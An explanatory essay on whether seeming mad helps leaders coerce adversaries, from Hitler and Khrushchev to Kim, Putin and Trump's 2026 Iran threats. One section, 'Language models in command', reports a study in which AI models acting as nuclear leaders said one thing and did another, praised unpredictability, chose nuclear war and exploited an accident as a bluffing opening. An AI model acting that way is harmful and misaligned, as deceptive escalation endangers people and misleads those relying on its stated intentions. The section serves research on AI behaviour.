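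Much of the evidence about the Bush administration comes from memoirs that its members wrote after the invasion, when they had strong reason to portray Saddam as impossible to coexist with. The British profile and two State Department memorandums from 2001 and 2002 are better evidence, because analysts wrote them before the war. They show that officials saw him as ambitious and inclined to take risks, but not that this perception was the decisive reason for the invasion. The attacks of September 2001 and the administration's general willingness to intervene abroad also pushed it towards war, as McManus acknowledges.

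**Muammar al-Qaddafi**, in his confrontation with the Reagan administration, is her example of a leader who never seems able to weigh consequences. In 1977, State Department officials were already wondering whether he had "finally gone totally insane". There were rumours in intelligence circles that an incurable disease explained his behaviour, and the CIA judged that nobody could control him. In April 1986, after the bombing of a Berlin discotheque, Reagan ordered air strikes on Libya. He personally chose one of the targets, a barracks that contained Qaddafi's home and a terrorism command centre. The White House had a statement ready in case Qaddafi died, calling his death "a fortunate by-product of our act of self-defense".

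Reagan said publicly that the strikes would give Qaddafi reasons to change his behaviour, which would have made little sense if Qaddafi could not respond to reasons. McManus thinks the real hope was to kill him, and she notes that senior officials do not seriously discuss in their memoirs how he might react. They mostly justify the strikes as necessary to protect America's reputation with other adversaries. Qaddafi survived and later renounced terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, so he could apparently weigh consequences. That ability did not help him in 1986 because the people deciding whether to bomb him did not believe he had it.

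### Why only Hitler gained

Of Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam and Qaddafi, only Hitler seemed certain to carry out his threat and also seemed like someone who might keep his promise. The American government was not certain that Khrushchev would carry out his threat and decided to accept the risk. Saddam and Qaddafi frightened American officials, but the officials did not expect concessions to end the danger from either man.

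Military strength could instead account for much of the difference between these four cases. The leaders whose madness seemed limited led great powers, Germany in 1938 and the Soviet Union in 1958, while those whose madness seemed general led Iraq and Libya, which were far weaker than the United States. McManus answers that a stronger Saddam would not necessarily have been safer, because the Bush administration attacked partly to stop him becoming stronger. That is plausible, but governments usually find it much harder to launch a preventive war against a country that can hit back.

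Comparisons over time are more useful because they follow one leader as his reputation changes. Saddam expelled the inspectors in 1998. President Clinton responded with air strikes and then largely tolerated their absence. His administration considered Saddam dangerous but thought he cared most about keeping power and would respond to pressure. The Bush administration faced much the same Iraqi army but decided to remove him. The September 2001 attacks had changed American attitudes to risk, so this comparison isn't clean either, but it suggests that Saddam's weakness alone did not determine how the United States treated him.

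Hitler offers a similar comparison. After he broke his promise and occupied Prague in March 1939, British leaders could no longer believe that his ambitions stopped at uniting Germans. When he threatened Poland that summer, Britain and France stood by it, and they declared war in September. Germany was no weaker than it had been at Munich, and Hitler was no less frightening. But the advantage he had gained from seeming mad about one thing lasted less than a year, because he could no longer assure them that giving in would satisfy him.

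All four men were dictators, so it is unclear whether an elected leader could acquire such a reputation. McManus also points to research by Brian Rathbun, who considers Winston Churchill and Ronald Reagan successful leaders who did not think in strictly rational ways. Rathbun calls them romantics rather than madmen. A leader can thus depart from cold calculation without getting the kind of reputation that McManus's statistics measure.

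### Do nuclear weapons change the odds?

The madman theory began as an answer to a nuclear problem, but few of the disputes in these statistics involved nuclear threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied more than 200 compellent threats and found that states with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than states without them. McManus reports that in Sechser and Fuhrmann's case studies, Nixon, Khrushchev and North Korea's leaders all failed to convince their opponents that they were mad enough to carry out a nuclear threat.

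Other scholars do find that nuclear weapons bring leverage. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, in *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), found that nuclear states did better in crises against non-nuclear opponents. Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), found that when two nuclear states confronted each other, the one with the larger arsenal was more likely to achieve its aims.

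The two sides partly count different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann look at demands that a target change something or hand something over. The other side looks at crises, which also include cases where a state successfully defends what it already has, and even sceptics expect nuclear weapons to help with that. Nuclear states could therefore do well in crises overall and still find it hard to force others to give things up. Neither set of results separates leaders who seemed mad from those who did not, so the debate shows how difficult nuclear compellence may be, but not that madness makes it easier.

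### Living with a leader who seems mad

In *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (2020), Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge attribute the poor record of madman strategies to problems with signalling, credibility and reassurance. A target may misread the leader's behaviour, understand it but think he is bluffing, or believe him but doubt that complying will bring safety. Nixon's alert had a signalling problem, Khrushchev's ultimatum had a credibility problem, and Saddam and Qaddafi had difficulty reassuring their targets.

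States that cannot remove a frightening leader sometimes ask him for a nonaggression pact. Poland signed one with Hitler in 1934, and Saudi Arabia signed one with Saddam in 1989. Researchers have since combined McManus's reputation scores with a database of alliance treaties to see whether this is a general pattern. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were more likely to enter such pacts, but those with a moderate reputation were not. The effect was weaker for countries that were far from the leader or had more allies to protect them, as one would expect if fear drove them to sign.

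A nonaggression pact binds both sides, at least on paper, and the other government signs it to get a promise of peace rather than to give up something such as territory. These leaders may therefore be gaining less from their reputations than the pacts might suggest. A leader has his own reasons for signing. A pact can reduce his diplomatic isolation and discourage his neighbours from forming a coalition against him, and by behaving reasonably towards some countries he can make his madness look limited to his quarrels with others. Much of what he gains is relief from problems that his reputation helped to create.

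An agreement signed by a leader with a reputation for madness may still be worth very little. Hitler invaded Poland five years after signing a pact with it. Saddam kept the peace with Saudi Arabia for about a year before he invaded Kuwait, and the Saudis then joined the coalition that drove his forces out.

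## How do people at home and abroad react to a leader who seems mad?

Experiments support the madman theory more than the historical record does. In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Joshua Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments and found that being perceived as mad gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but does significant political damage at home, which could reduce the gain abroad.

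In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read slightly different versions of a story and compare their answers. If those who read about a mad-seeming leader are more willing to back down, the researchers can attribute the difference to the description, because the groups otherwise differ only by chance. The news reports that McManus used do not allow this inference.

This difference in method may partly explain why Schwartz found more support for the theory than McManus did in her historical data. A story can make a leader seem mad in a sentence, but a real leader has to earn the reputation, often by threatening or invading his neighbours, and the historical data also reflect the harm done to him by the enemies he makes. The two results could both be right if being thought mad brings a little leverage but earning the reputation does a leader more harm than the leverage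 is worth. The historical results matter more to a leader who is considering the method, because he would have to earn the reputation and face all the harm that comes with it.

McManus has also used a survey and survey experiments to test her argument about the commitment problem. If seeming mad makes a leader's threats more believable but promises less believable, the two effects should partly cancel out, leaving a modest net benefit.

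### The price at home

Voters want competent leaders, so they are unlikely to warm to one who seems crazy. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, a commentary that draws on its author's surveys of the American public, traces this concern to Alexander Hamilton, who thought defects of character made John Adams, a president from his own party, unfit for office. Nixon made a similar point in a private conversation in 1973, saying that the United States would never have a madman as president because its system "throws them out".

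Disapproval at home matters abroad because the target also considers whether the leader will be able to carry out his threat. In the earlier invented example, the target should comply if refusing raises the chance of war by more than one percentage point. Suppose it thinks the leader is 10% likely to be mad, and that a madman would attack 30% of the time after a refusal but never after compliance. Refusing then carries a 3% risk of war, so the target should comply. But if it also thinks there is a 70% chance that opponents at home would stop him, the risk falls to 0.9% and the target should refuse.

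Responsible Statecraft's example is the trade war that President Donald Trump began in 2025. By one estimate, his tariffs could have raised prices for the average American household by almost $5,000 that year, so foreign governments had grounds to suspect a bluff. A reputation for craziness might have made his threats more believable. But the public and the business community reacted badly, and Trump paused the tariffs for 90 days before making any deals. He later cut tariffs on China from 145% to 30% without getting any specific, substantive concession. Foreign governments could reasonably doubt that he would restore the tariffs, and his retreat may also have made him look less crazy than he wanted.

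In response to the threats, the European Union, Vietnam and Israel did offer to lower trade barriers if Trump removed the tariffs, and Britain made limited concessions. The case is weak evidence about the effects of seeming mad, since a president with a reputation for sanity would have met much of the same resistance to higher prices. But it does show how quickly a leader can lose leverage once foreigners see that his own public won't accept the consequences of his threat.

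It is less clear that this would happen with a nuclear threat. Tariffs hurt for months, which gives voters time to object and the president time to retreat. A nuclear strike could be over before the public knew about it. To restrain a leader, disapproval would have to come earlier, while he was still building his reputation, and lose him an election or the cooperation of his officials. An autocrat has less to fear from voters, though he still needs his generals and party colleagues. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch nuclear weapons, according to *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers.

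In theory, disapproval at home could make a leader's apparent madness more credible, because fewer sane bluffers would copy an act that loses votes. But foreigners would have to see that disapproval. According to Responsible Statecraft, fear of disapproval was a key reason Nixon hid his madman strategy from Americans. A president who hides the act from voters does not gain this extra credibility. If he performs it in public, he may convince foreigners that he is mad but then lack the support to carry out his threat.

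### Anger across a table

People who defend unpredictability as a tactic also cite laboratory studies of negotiation. Marwan Sinaceur and colleagues reported in 2013 that people conceded more to a counterpart who switched between anger and another emotion than to one who stayed angry. The switching seemed to make participants feel less in control of the outcome. This is probably the closest laboratory parallel to Ellsberg's erratic blackmailer.

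Gerben van Kleef and Stéphane Côté found in 2007 that anger can also backfire. People in a weak bargaining position tended to give way to it, but those in a strong position were liable to become more demanding if they thought the anger was inappropriate.

A state with second-strike capability is powerful in at least one sense, because it can punish an attacker, so the warning about powerful opponents seems the more relevant of the two findings. The stakes are also far lower in the laboratory, where the worst that normally happens to a participant is a bad deal or no deal. The bargaining usually ends with the agreement, so participants needn't worry that an angry counterpart will be back next month with a bigger demand. These studies therefore leave out most of the commitment problem, which did much of the damage in the historical cases.

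Diplomats also know more about each other than strangers in a laboratory do, and Seanon Wong's finding about outbursts by normally stoic leaders depends on this knowledge. When a stoic leader shouts, his opponents learn that the issue matters to him because they know he rarely shouts. A leader who tries to be unpredictable by losing his temper regularly will teach his opponents to expect it, as Khrushchev did. Wong's reasoning favours a leader who is calm about almost everything, which is close to the situational madness that McManus thinks works best.

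Anger may also make a leader look incompetent. In a conventional dispute, this could encourage the other side to stand firm, because it would expect an incompetent enemy to fight badly and inflict few losses. Nuclear weapons weaken that argument, since even a poorly run government could destroy several cities.

### From a questionnaire to a crisis

Survey respondents don't have to live with the humiliation if their country backs down, or risk being killed if it stands firm. It is hard to know which way this biases their answers. Real danger might make leaders more willing to concede, but leaders also feel pressures that a respondent can easily ignore, such as Eisenhower's fear in 1959 that retreating from Berlin would ruin America's position in the world. A government in a crisis can also consult its intelligence services and wait, whereas a respondent usually has only a few paragraphs to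 go on.

Researchers can at least question people closer to power. Michal Smetana and his co-authors recruited British parliamentarians, along with American and British government employees in policy roles, to test whether public support for a nuclear strike would affect their views on using nuclear weapons first.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) presented British members of parliament and two samples of British citizens with a nuclear threat in a scenario where Russia invades Estonia. They compared threats that humans would carry out with threats backed by an automated launch system, and found that automation could make a threat more credible and respondents more willing to back down. A leader who gives up some control over the weapons is less able to back out, so the target has less reason to hope that he will.

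This supports one part of the madman theory, because the threat became more believable once a sane person was less able to call it off. But the leader did not have to seem irrational. Automation may also avoid some of the madman's difficulty in assuring opponents that backing down will prevent an attack. In principle, a system built to fire only if an invasion continues will not fire if the invasion stops, while a leader with a reputation for rage might still attack. In practice, a malfunction could start the war anyway, and Schwartz and Horowitz regard such systems as extremely dangerous.

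The members of parliament were still answering questions about an imaginary war. Experiments like these can make it more plausible that a reputation for madness strengthens a threat, but the size of the effect in a survey is a poor guide to its size in a nuclear crisis. Schwartz's finding about disapproval at home should apply better to a real crisis. American survey respondents are doubtful stand-ins for a Russian or Chinese leader, but they are the people whose disapproval an American president would have to worry about.

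### Language models in command

A computer simulation can follow a whole crisis, whereas survey respondents usually react to a single situation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three large language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each of 21 games, two models, or two copies of the same one, moved simultaneously. Every turn, each model announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

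Payne, of King's College London, calls Gemini "The Madman". Its written reasoning often described a reputation for unpredictability as useful, and its actions matched its announcements only about half the time, compared with 72–75% for the other two models. The table shows each model's wins against the others, how often opponents rated its recent announcements as highly credible or not credible, and how often its reasoning treated unpredictability as a strategy.

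| Model | Wins in 12 games | Rated highly credible | Rated not credible | Turns with unpredictability as a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 51% | 8% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 52% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 | 21% | 21% | 29% |

Gemini was also the only model to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war, which it did by the fourth turn of one game. When it played against a copy of itself, the game went nuclear on the first turn.

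The table's twelve games are too few to refute the madman theory. A player with an even chance of winning each game would win four or fewer of the twelve about one time in five. The instructions may also have produced some of the behaviour, because Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. When Claude played that leader against a copy of itself, it wrote a similar line about the value of an "unpredictable reputation".

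A more serious problem is that the models made no concessions in 21 games, although they had eight ways to do so, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. A strategy for extracting concessions can hardly succeed against such players. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25% of the time. The winners won by gaining ground or by overwhelming the other side.

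GPT-5.2's games show how far unpredictability is from coercion. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline, mostly through restraint, but won six of the eight with one. In some of the games with a deadline, it built up a record of caution and then escalated suddenly when time was running out. Its opponents didn't foresee this, so in one sense GPT-5.2 succeeded more than Gemini at being unpredictable. But this kind of surprise gives a player no bargaining power, because an opponent has to see a threat coming before it can yield to it.

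Press reports made the results sound even more alarming. AI Frontiers repeats a claim that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". Payne's 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which include alerts and posturing. The share of its games in which a model used tactical nuclear weapons ranged from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude, which is still high given that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

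The language models in Payne's games differ from governments in ways that matter for the theory. Payne cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and did not properly account for differences between opponents. A player that hardly distinguishes a mad opponent from a sane one is a poor subject for testing whether seeming mad helps. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his games in English, and explores whether the cultural associations of another language could make a model more restrained. The models had also almost certainly learned from texts about Schelling and Nixon, so Gemini's praise of unpredictability may repeat the theory rather than independently support it.

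AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would never hand such a decision to a machine, or follow its advice against their own judgement. If so, the games are weak evidence of what any government would do, but they can still help identify what to look for in the records of real crises. In Payne's games, a random accident occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and only that player was told it was an accident. After one of these accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the mistake had opened a "madman" window, since the opponent might now expect it to escalate unpredictably. Historians could check whether any government has tried to exploit its own accident in this way.

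## What have Kim, Putin and Trump gained from seeming unpredictable?

Kim Jong Un, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump all command nuclear weapons, and all three have made threats extreme enough for others to question their judgement. They have gained little compared with what they threatened. Nuclear warnings probably helped Putin keep Western troops out of Ukraine, and Kim's regime has survived, but both results can be explained without madness. Trump has not obtained the settlements he demanded from North Korea and Iran. The evidence is thinner than for Hitler or Khrushchev, because governments have not yet opened most of the records that would show what officials believed in private.

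### Kim and Trump, 2017–2019

In 2017 Trump wanted North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons, and Kim wanted to keep them without being attacked. Trump promised "fire and fury like the world has never seen". In his first speech to the United Nations General Assembly that September, he threatened to totally destroy North Korea, according to WVIA's *Trump heads to the U.N. looking for wins after a rough week* (2026). The Bulwark reports that he also ordered new plans for bombing the country's nuclear and missile sites, a policy that became known as the "bloody nose". Kim's government threatened to fire missiles into the sea near Guam, an American territory with large military bases, and tested a missile with enough range to reach the American mainland.

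McManus told Chakraborty that Kim's reputation for madness was probably stronger than Nixon's or Putin's, because extreme threats and surprising acts, such as having an uncle and a brother killed, made him look both extreme and unpredictable. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, South Korea's president worried that Kim's mental state was "uncontrollable", while other observers drew the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour. The journalist Fred Kaplan told WNYC Studios that many foreign leaders found Trump genuinely erratic, and that China seemed to be putting a little pressure on North Korea.

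The two men then met in Singapore in June 2018 and in Hanoi in February 2019. Kim paused his nuclear and long-range missile tests, and Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea. The Hanoi meeting collapsed because they disagreed over how much sanctions relief Kim should get for closing part of his nuclear programme. Kim kept his arsenal, so Trump's attempt at compellence failed.

The threats may still have accomplished something. The National Interest's *Trump Is Using the Madman Theory in North Korea Policy* attributes Kim's turn to diplomacy partly to fear that Trump might start a war. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits others. Kim had announced in November 2017 that his nuclear force was complete, which left him freer to stop testing and negotiate. South Korea's new president was eager for talks, and international sanctions had become much tighter. Even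 if fear did lead Kim to negotiate, he made no irreversible concessions, and he later resumed long-range missile tests.

Kim's gains are also hard to credit to his reputation. The political scientist Stephen Walt (2017) thought the Kim family's behaviour had been "crudely effective" at keeping it in power but had achieved little else, since North Korea was still isolated and poor while the South had become prosperous. Even the regime's survival has other likely causes, including Chinese support, the artillery within range of Seoul and the nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein and Qaddafi had similar reputations but no nuclear weapons, and the United States attacked both. Kim's arsenal may have protected him from the dangers of seeming mad, without that reputation making the arsenal more useful.

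### Putin's warnings over Ukraine

When Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. *Madmen and Nuclear Weapons* (Wittner, 2026) cites a Voice of America count of 27 public nuclear threats by Putin between then and December 2024. Asked in one television interview whether Russia was ready for nuclear war, Putin replied that weapons "exist to be used".

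Putin wanted to deter NATO countries from joining the fighting. He also wanted to compel them to stop arming Ukraine, and to compel Ukraine to accept the loss of territory. He did much better at deterrence than at compellence.

No NATO country sent its forces to fight Russia. In March 2022 the alliance rejected Ukraine's request for a no-fly zone, because shooting down Russian aircraft could have started a much wider war. That October, President Joe Biden told Democratic donors that Putin was "not joking" about tactical nuclear weapons. The American government took the danger seriously, but it did not have to think Putin irrational, because a calculating Russian leader might also use nuclear weapons to avoid losing a war against NATO. Schelling explained the West's restraint over Hungary in 1956 in much the same way, without reference to madness.

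The threats may also have delayed the supply of weapons to Ukraine, which can be valuable in a war even if the weapons eventually arrive. The United States at first withheld tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles, and it did not let Ukraine fire those missiles deep into Russia until November 2024. It feared escalation, but it also had limited stocks and Ukrainian crews needed time to train, so it is hard to say how many months of delay the threats caused.

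Wittner writes that Putin threatened four times to use nuclear weapons against Germany if it delivered Leopard tanks to Ukraine. Germany delivered them in 2023, and Russia did not attack it. Putin also failed to frighten Ukraine into giving up land. In September 2022 he claimed to have annexed four Ukrainian regions and promised to defend Russian territory by every available means. Ukraine recaptured the city of Kherson, in one of those regions, less than two months later.

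McManus thinks Putin came to be seen as a madman by invading Ukraine, and then tried to convince the West that he did not care about the consequences of using nuclear weapons. In her view, this reputation "faded a bit" because he never used them, even when the war went badly. Western governments could send one new kind of weapon, see that Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike, and then consider sending the next. But they never tested what he would do if NATO troops joined the fighting. His threats may have become much less effective at deterring arms deliveries while still deterring direct intervention.

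### Trump and Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried a fifth of the world's traded oil and natural gas. Trump wanted the strait reopened and Iran's nuclear programme ended.

On 21 March Trump gave Iran 48 hours to open the strait or lose its power plants, then extended the deadline twice. On 5 April, Easter Sunday, he wrote in a post full of obscenities that Iran's leaders would be "living in Hell" if they didn't open it. Two days later he wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again". He announced a two-week ceasefire that evening, about 90 minutes before the deadline, according to the Associated Press's *How Trump went from threatening Iran's annihilation* (2026).

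He followed the same pattern for months. By early August, ABC News' *7 times Trump said he'd launch devastating strikes on Iran* (2026) had counted seven such threats and reversals. These are the main ones, along with his September speech to the United Nations:

| Date in 2026 | Threat | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Destroy Iran's power plants if the strait stays closed | Trump postpones the strikes, eventually to 6 April |
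| 5–7 April | "Hell", then the death of "a whole civilization" | Two-week ceasefire, later extended indefinitely |
| 17–18 May | "Nothing left" of Iran; a major attack | Trump calls off the attack on 18 May |
| Mid-June | Heavy strikes that night; later seizure of Kharg Island, Iran's oil hub | Trump cancels the strikes within hours; interim deal on 17 June |
| 31 July | Hit Iran "very hard" | Trump calls off the strikes late on 1 August |
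| 22 September | "Annihilate the Islamic Republic" | Neither a deal nor annihilation by early December |

### Did the April threat work?

Iran accepted a ceasefire within hours of the threat, and Trump made the truce conditional on reopening the strait. The National's *Trump's Iran U-turns feed 'Taco' narrative* (2026) reports that his supporters think he applied as much pressure as possible while avoiding an unnecessary war. The threat may also have worked through other countries. Pakistan led a frantic effort to prevent further escalation, and two officials told the Associated Press that China had quietly helped. Nixon had similarly hoped that a frightened Moscow would press Hanoi. But outside governments had reason to intervene in 2026 whatever they thought of Trump's state of mind, because their oil supplies were in danger.

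The terms make the episode look more like a retreat. *The US and Iran have agreed a ceasefire* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Trump accepted a ten-point Iranian proposal as "a workable basis on which to negotiate", and that Iran's top security body called the outcome an "enduring defeat" for Washington. By 9 April, according to CBS News' *Iran accuses U.S. of violating ceasefire as Israeli attacks on Lebanon continue*, Iranian media were saying that Tehran had again suspended tanker traffic through the strait, which the White House denied. The Associated Press suggested that Trump may have backed down because he feared the kind of endless war he had promised voters he would avoid.

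The threat may have hastened a truce that both sides wanted, but it did not reliably reopen the Strait of Hormuz. In August, *Iran and the US say a Strait of Hormuz deal is close* (Becatoros, Magdy and Superville, 2026) reported that Iran's attacks on shipping had nearly stopped traffic there, and that the United States had neither toppled the Iranian government nor ended its nuclear programme.

Grammar of War's essay *Was Iran About to Get Nuked?* explains why Iranian leaders could have dismissed Trump's April threat. Trump had kept changing his war aims and had said that opening the strait was other navies' job. He was also threatening both to strike bridges and power plants, which would be conventional, and to destroy a civilisation, which the essay argues would take several nuclear explosions. An Iranian official could not tell which threat he meant, and might well have concluded that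 the more extreme one was just his way of negotiating. The essay adds that the threat gave even peaceable Iranians a reason to want a nuclear deterrent.

Iran's leaders also seem to have thought they could outlast Trump in the war. According to *Iran déjà vu*, an Associated Press analysis carried by WSOC-TV, they were betting on his shrinking stocks of munitions and the approaching midterm elections. About two-thirds of American adults told pollsters the war had not been worthwhile. Opponents can make this bet even if they think the president is mad, as long as they expect something to stop him.

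The June deal is the strongest evidence that pressure produced a concession, because Iran agreed to dilute its highly enriched uranium, which would make it less suitable for a weapon. But in return Trump waived sanctions on Iranian oil, which Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) called a major concession from Washington. Iran's agreement therefore cannot be credited to threats alone.

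The deal soon broke down. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said fighting had resumed after only 15 days. In a later interview, quoted in Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*, he asked what the point of an agreement would be "if it is violated two months later and war resumes". This is the assurance problem, which McManus thinks may partly explain why Iran was slow to negotiate. Araghchi had an interest in blaming Washington for the stalemate, but Iran had good reason to worry about this risk.

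### From the United Nations speech to December

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he had to make a "big decision" about whether to reach a deal with Iran or annihilate the Islamic Republic. In the same speech he predicted a deal right after the midterm elections, because Iran was waiting to see how he did in them. ABC News' *Trump in United Nations speech says 'big decision' ahead* (2026) counted at least eight earlier times he had backed away from large threats. American officials met Iranians for three hours that day, so the threat did not end diplomacy. The headline of The Irish Times' *Trump at the UN* (2026) described world leaders as "desensitised" to his tactics.

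The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trump did not get his deal with Iran. On 12 November he said the United States did not need one. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), Iran still had its enriched uranium, and inspectors were asking for access to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where they believed Iran was storing it. The association thought Trump was unlikely either to pursue an agreement or to escalate. A week later, Reuters' *Trump says US will 'see what happens' in conflict with Iran* (2026) described him as alternating between threatening to escalate and hinting that he might wind down the hostilities.

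On 1 December Trump said he was not seeking an agreement in any form, the Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported. He had put off his next decision on Iran until after the new year. The US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and the Treasury claimed to have halted Iran's oil trade. On 2 December Iran's military chief warned that if the United States hit Iranian energy plants, Iran would destroy oil terminals across the region, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January, Says 'Don't Feel Sorry'*. If Iran makes concessions in 2027, the blockade and the sanctions will explain them at least as well as fear of an unpredictable president.

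### Can a leader announce that he is unpredictable?

Nixon wanted his aides to privately spread rumours about his temper, but Trump has described his method openly. "We have to be unpredictable", he said about the Islamic State during his 2016 campaign, a remark Seitz and Talmadge quoted in their 2020 article. In 2024 he said he would not have to respond to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because President Xi Jinping knew he was crazy. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the erratic tariffs of April 2025 as "strategic uncertainty", a term he took from game theory.

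A leader who says his outbursts are a strategy gives his opponents even better reason to discount them than Haldeman's memoir gave Nixon's opponents. McManus adds that a leader now has to keep up an image of madness across many more sources of information than Nixon did, and any of them may show him behaving reasonably.

Announcing the strategy does not make it useless, though. Foreign governments may know that Trump values unpredictability and still be unable to guess his next move. Publicity mainly deprives him of the claim that he cannot control himself. A threat that would be suicidal to carry out depends on that claim far more than a threat to impose tariffs does.

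### An erratic driver who still brakes

Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, think Trump has acquired a reputation as a reckless president who still cares about costs, which is much less useful than a reputation for madness. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The driver of the bigger car normally has the advantage because a crash would hurt her less, but they point out that a drunk in the smaller car can reverse this if he no longer notices the danger. In their view, other governments have seen that Trump does notice it. After his retreat on tariffs in April 2025, he admitted that the United States could not sustain its trade war with China at the existing level.

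Trump's demands were also hard to satisfy. He justified his tariffs on Canada by citing its low defence spending, its failure to stop fentanyl smuggling and its trade practices, so Canadian officials could not tell which concession would end them. They also had reason to doubt that any would, because Canada had renegotiated the North American trade agreement at his insistence during his first term, and he then reopened the dispute over the new agreement. Seitz and Talmadge, borrowing from the political scientist Reid Pauly, compare such threats to a police officer saying "Stop, though I may decide to shoot anyway."

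They accept that Trump has won concessions, including some from Britain, but credit them to America's economic strength. That seems right for trade, where a large market gives any president leverage. But the explanation is hard to test, because Trump's temperament and America's market are both present in every negotiation. Comparing how the same countries responded to similar demands from calmer presidents would help separate their effects.

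### When volatility becomes normal

In an essay republished by Asia Times, the political scientist Andrew Latham argues that Nixon's approach depended on conditions that have disappeared. Information traveled slowly through diplomats and intelligence officers, so a leader's state of mind could remain a mystery. Soviet leaders were cautious and feared miscalculation. Nixon's erratic acts stood out because the American government otherwise seemed orderly. Latham thinks that more instability does not frighten Iran, Russia and China because they already see the world as unstable, and that constant reversals only lead them to expect unpredictability.

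Latham's point about contrast is the most convincing, and it matches Seanon Wong's finding about stoic leaders. When a president threatens destruction every few weeks, an opponent has difficulty telling which threats are serious. That can be dangerous as well as ineffective, because the opponent may ignore a threat that the president intends to carry out. Latham's historical claim is weaker, because the secret alert of 1969 met all his conditions and still achieved no visible result.

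### What unexecuted threats cost

Critics call Trump's reversals "TACO" ("Trump always chickens out"). An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a reputation could weaken a threat. A target initially sees an even chance that a leader is serious. A serious leader would carry out half of the threats that the target defies, and a bluffer would carry out none, so the target thinks defiance brings a 25% chance of attack. If it defies the leader once and nothing happens, its estimate falls to about 17%. After six empty threats the estimate is below 1%, the threshold for complying in the earlier example, and after eight it is about 0.2%.

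Trump's record does not fit the example perfectly. Some of his reversals followed movement in the talks, so Iran had not simply defied him each time. He had also started the war, and after the June deal broke down, American forces bombed Iranian bridges and other infrastructure, according to Gulf News' *Trump's shifting Iran war rhetoric, in his own words*. Iranian leaders therefore had good reason to expect further conventional strikes, but much less reason to expect annihilation, which he had threatened repeatedly and never attempted.

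A leader can protect his credibility by carrying out his threats, but by then coercion has failed. The Bulwark recounts that in October 1998 the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević asked the American envoy Richard Holbrooke whether the United States was crazy enough to bomb his country over Kosovo. Holbrooke said it was, and within months American aircraft were bombing Belgrade. The United States could recover from that campaign and make more threats afterwards, whereas a leader who carries out a suicidal nuclear threat cannot benefit in this way from having kept his word.

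### The best case for unpredictability

An article posted by Vandenbroeck quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying he is "100 percent certain" that Trump's unpredictability benefited the United States. The article also includes two more specific claims. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argues that Putin did not invade Ukraine during Trump's first term because he "could not be sure how Trump would respond". The columnist Shadi Hamid credits Trump's madman strategy with pressuring Israel to accept a ceasefire in Gaza.

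The claim about Putin matches what the theory would predict if unpredictability deterred attacks, since an invader has to plan for the worst response and uncertainty makes that response harder to rule out. But the claim is nearly impossible to check without Russian records. Putin may not have been ready to invade before 2021, or may have hoped to get what he wanted from Trump without a war. Latham thinks Russia has treated Trump's ambiguous signals over Ukraine in his second term as permission to continue its campaign. An American president can put pressure on Israel over Gaza without seeming mad, because Israel depends on American weapons and diplomatic support.

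In *It's a Mad Mad Mad Madman's World*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner considers the argument that a president who talks about seizing an ally's territory convinces rivals he could do anything, but doubts it will work. Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, is the obvious test. In January 2026 Latham wrote that Trump's threats had strained NATO without making Denmark comply. By September, however, Trump had an agreement with Denmark and Greenland that formalised American rights there. His defenders can fairly count this as a gain, but he had wanted to own the island, and the United States already had extensive military rights there under a 1951 treaty.

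Latham defends a narrower kind of uncertainty. The United States has long declined to say whether it would fight if China attacked Taiwan, and he thinks this still makes Beijing cautious. The policy leaves China unsure only about that decision. It does not require Chinese leaders to believe that the American president is mad, and they can avoid the danger by not attacking.

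## Would a sane government carry out a nuclear threat against a rival's AI programme?

A sane government would probably not start an all-out nuclear war to stop a rival's AI programme, even one it greatly feared, but it might take smaller steps that carried some risk of such a war. The threat considered here is "stop your AGI programme or face a nuclear attack", made by a lagging state, meaning a nuclear-armed state that expects a rival to reach AGI first. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The rival also has nuclear weapons and can strike back.

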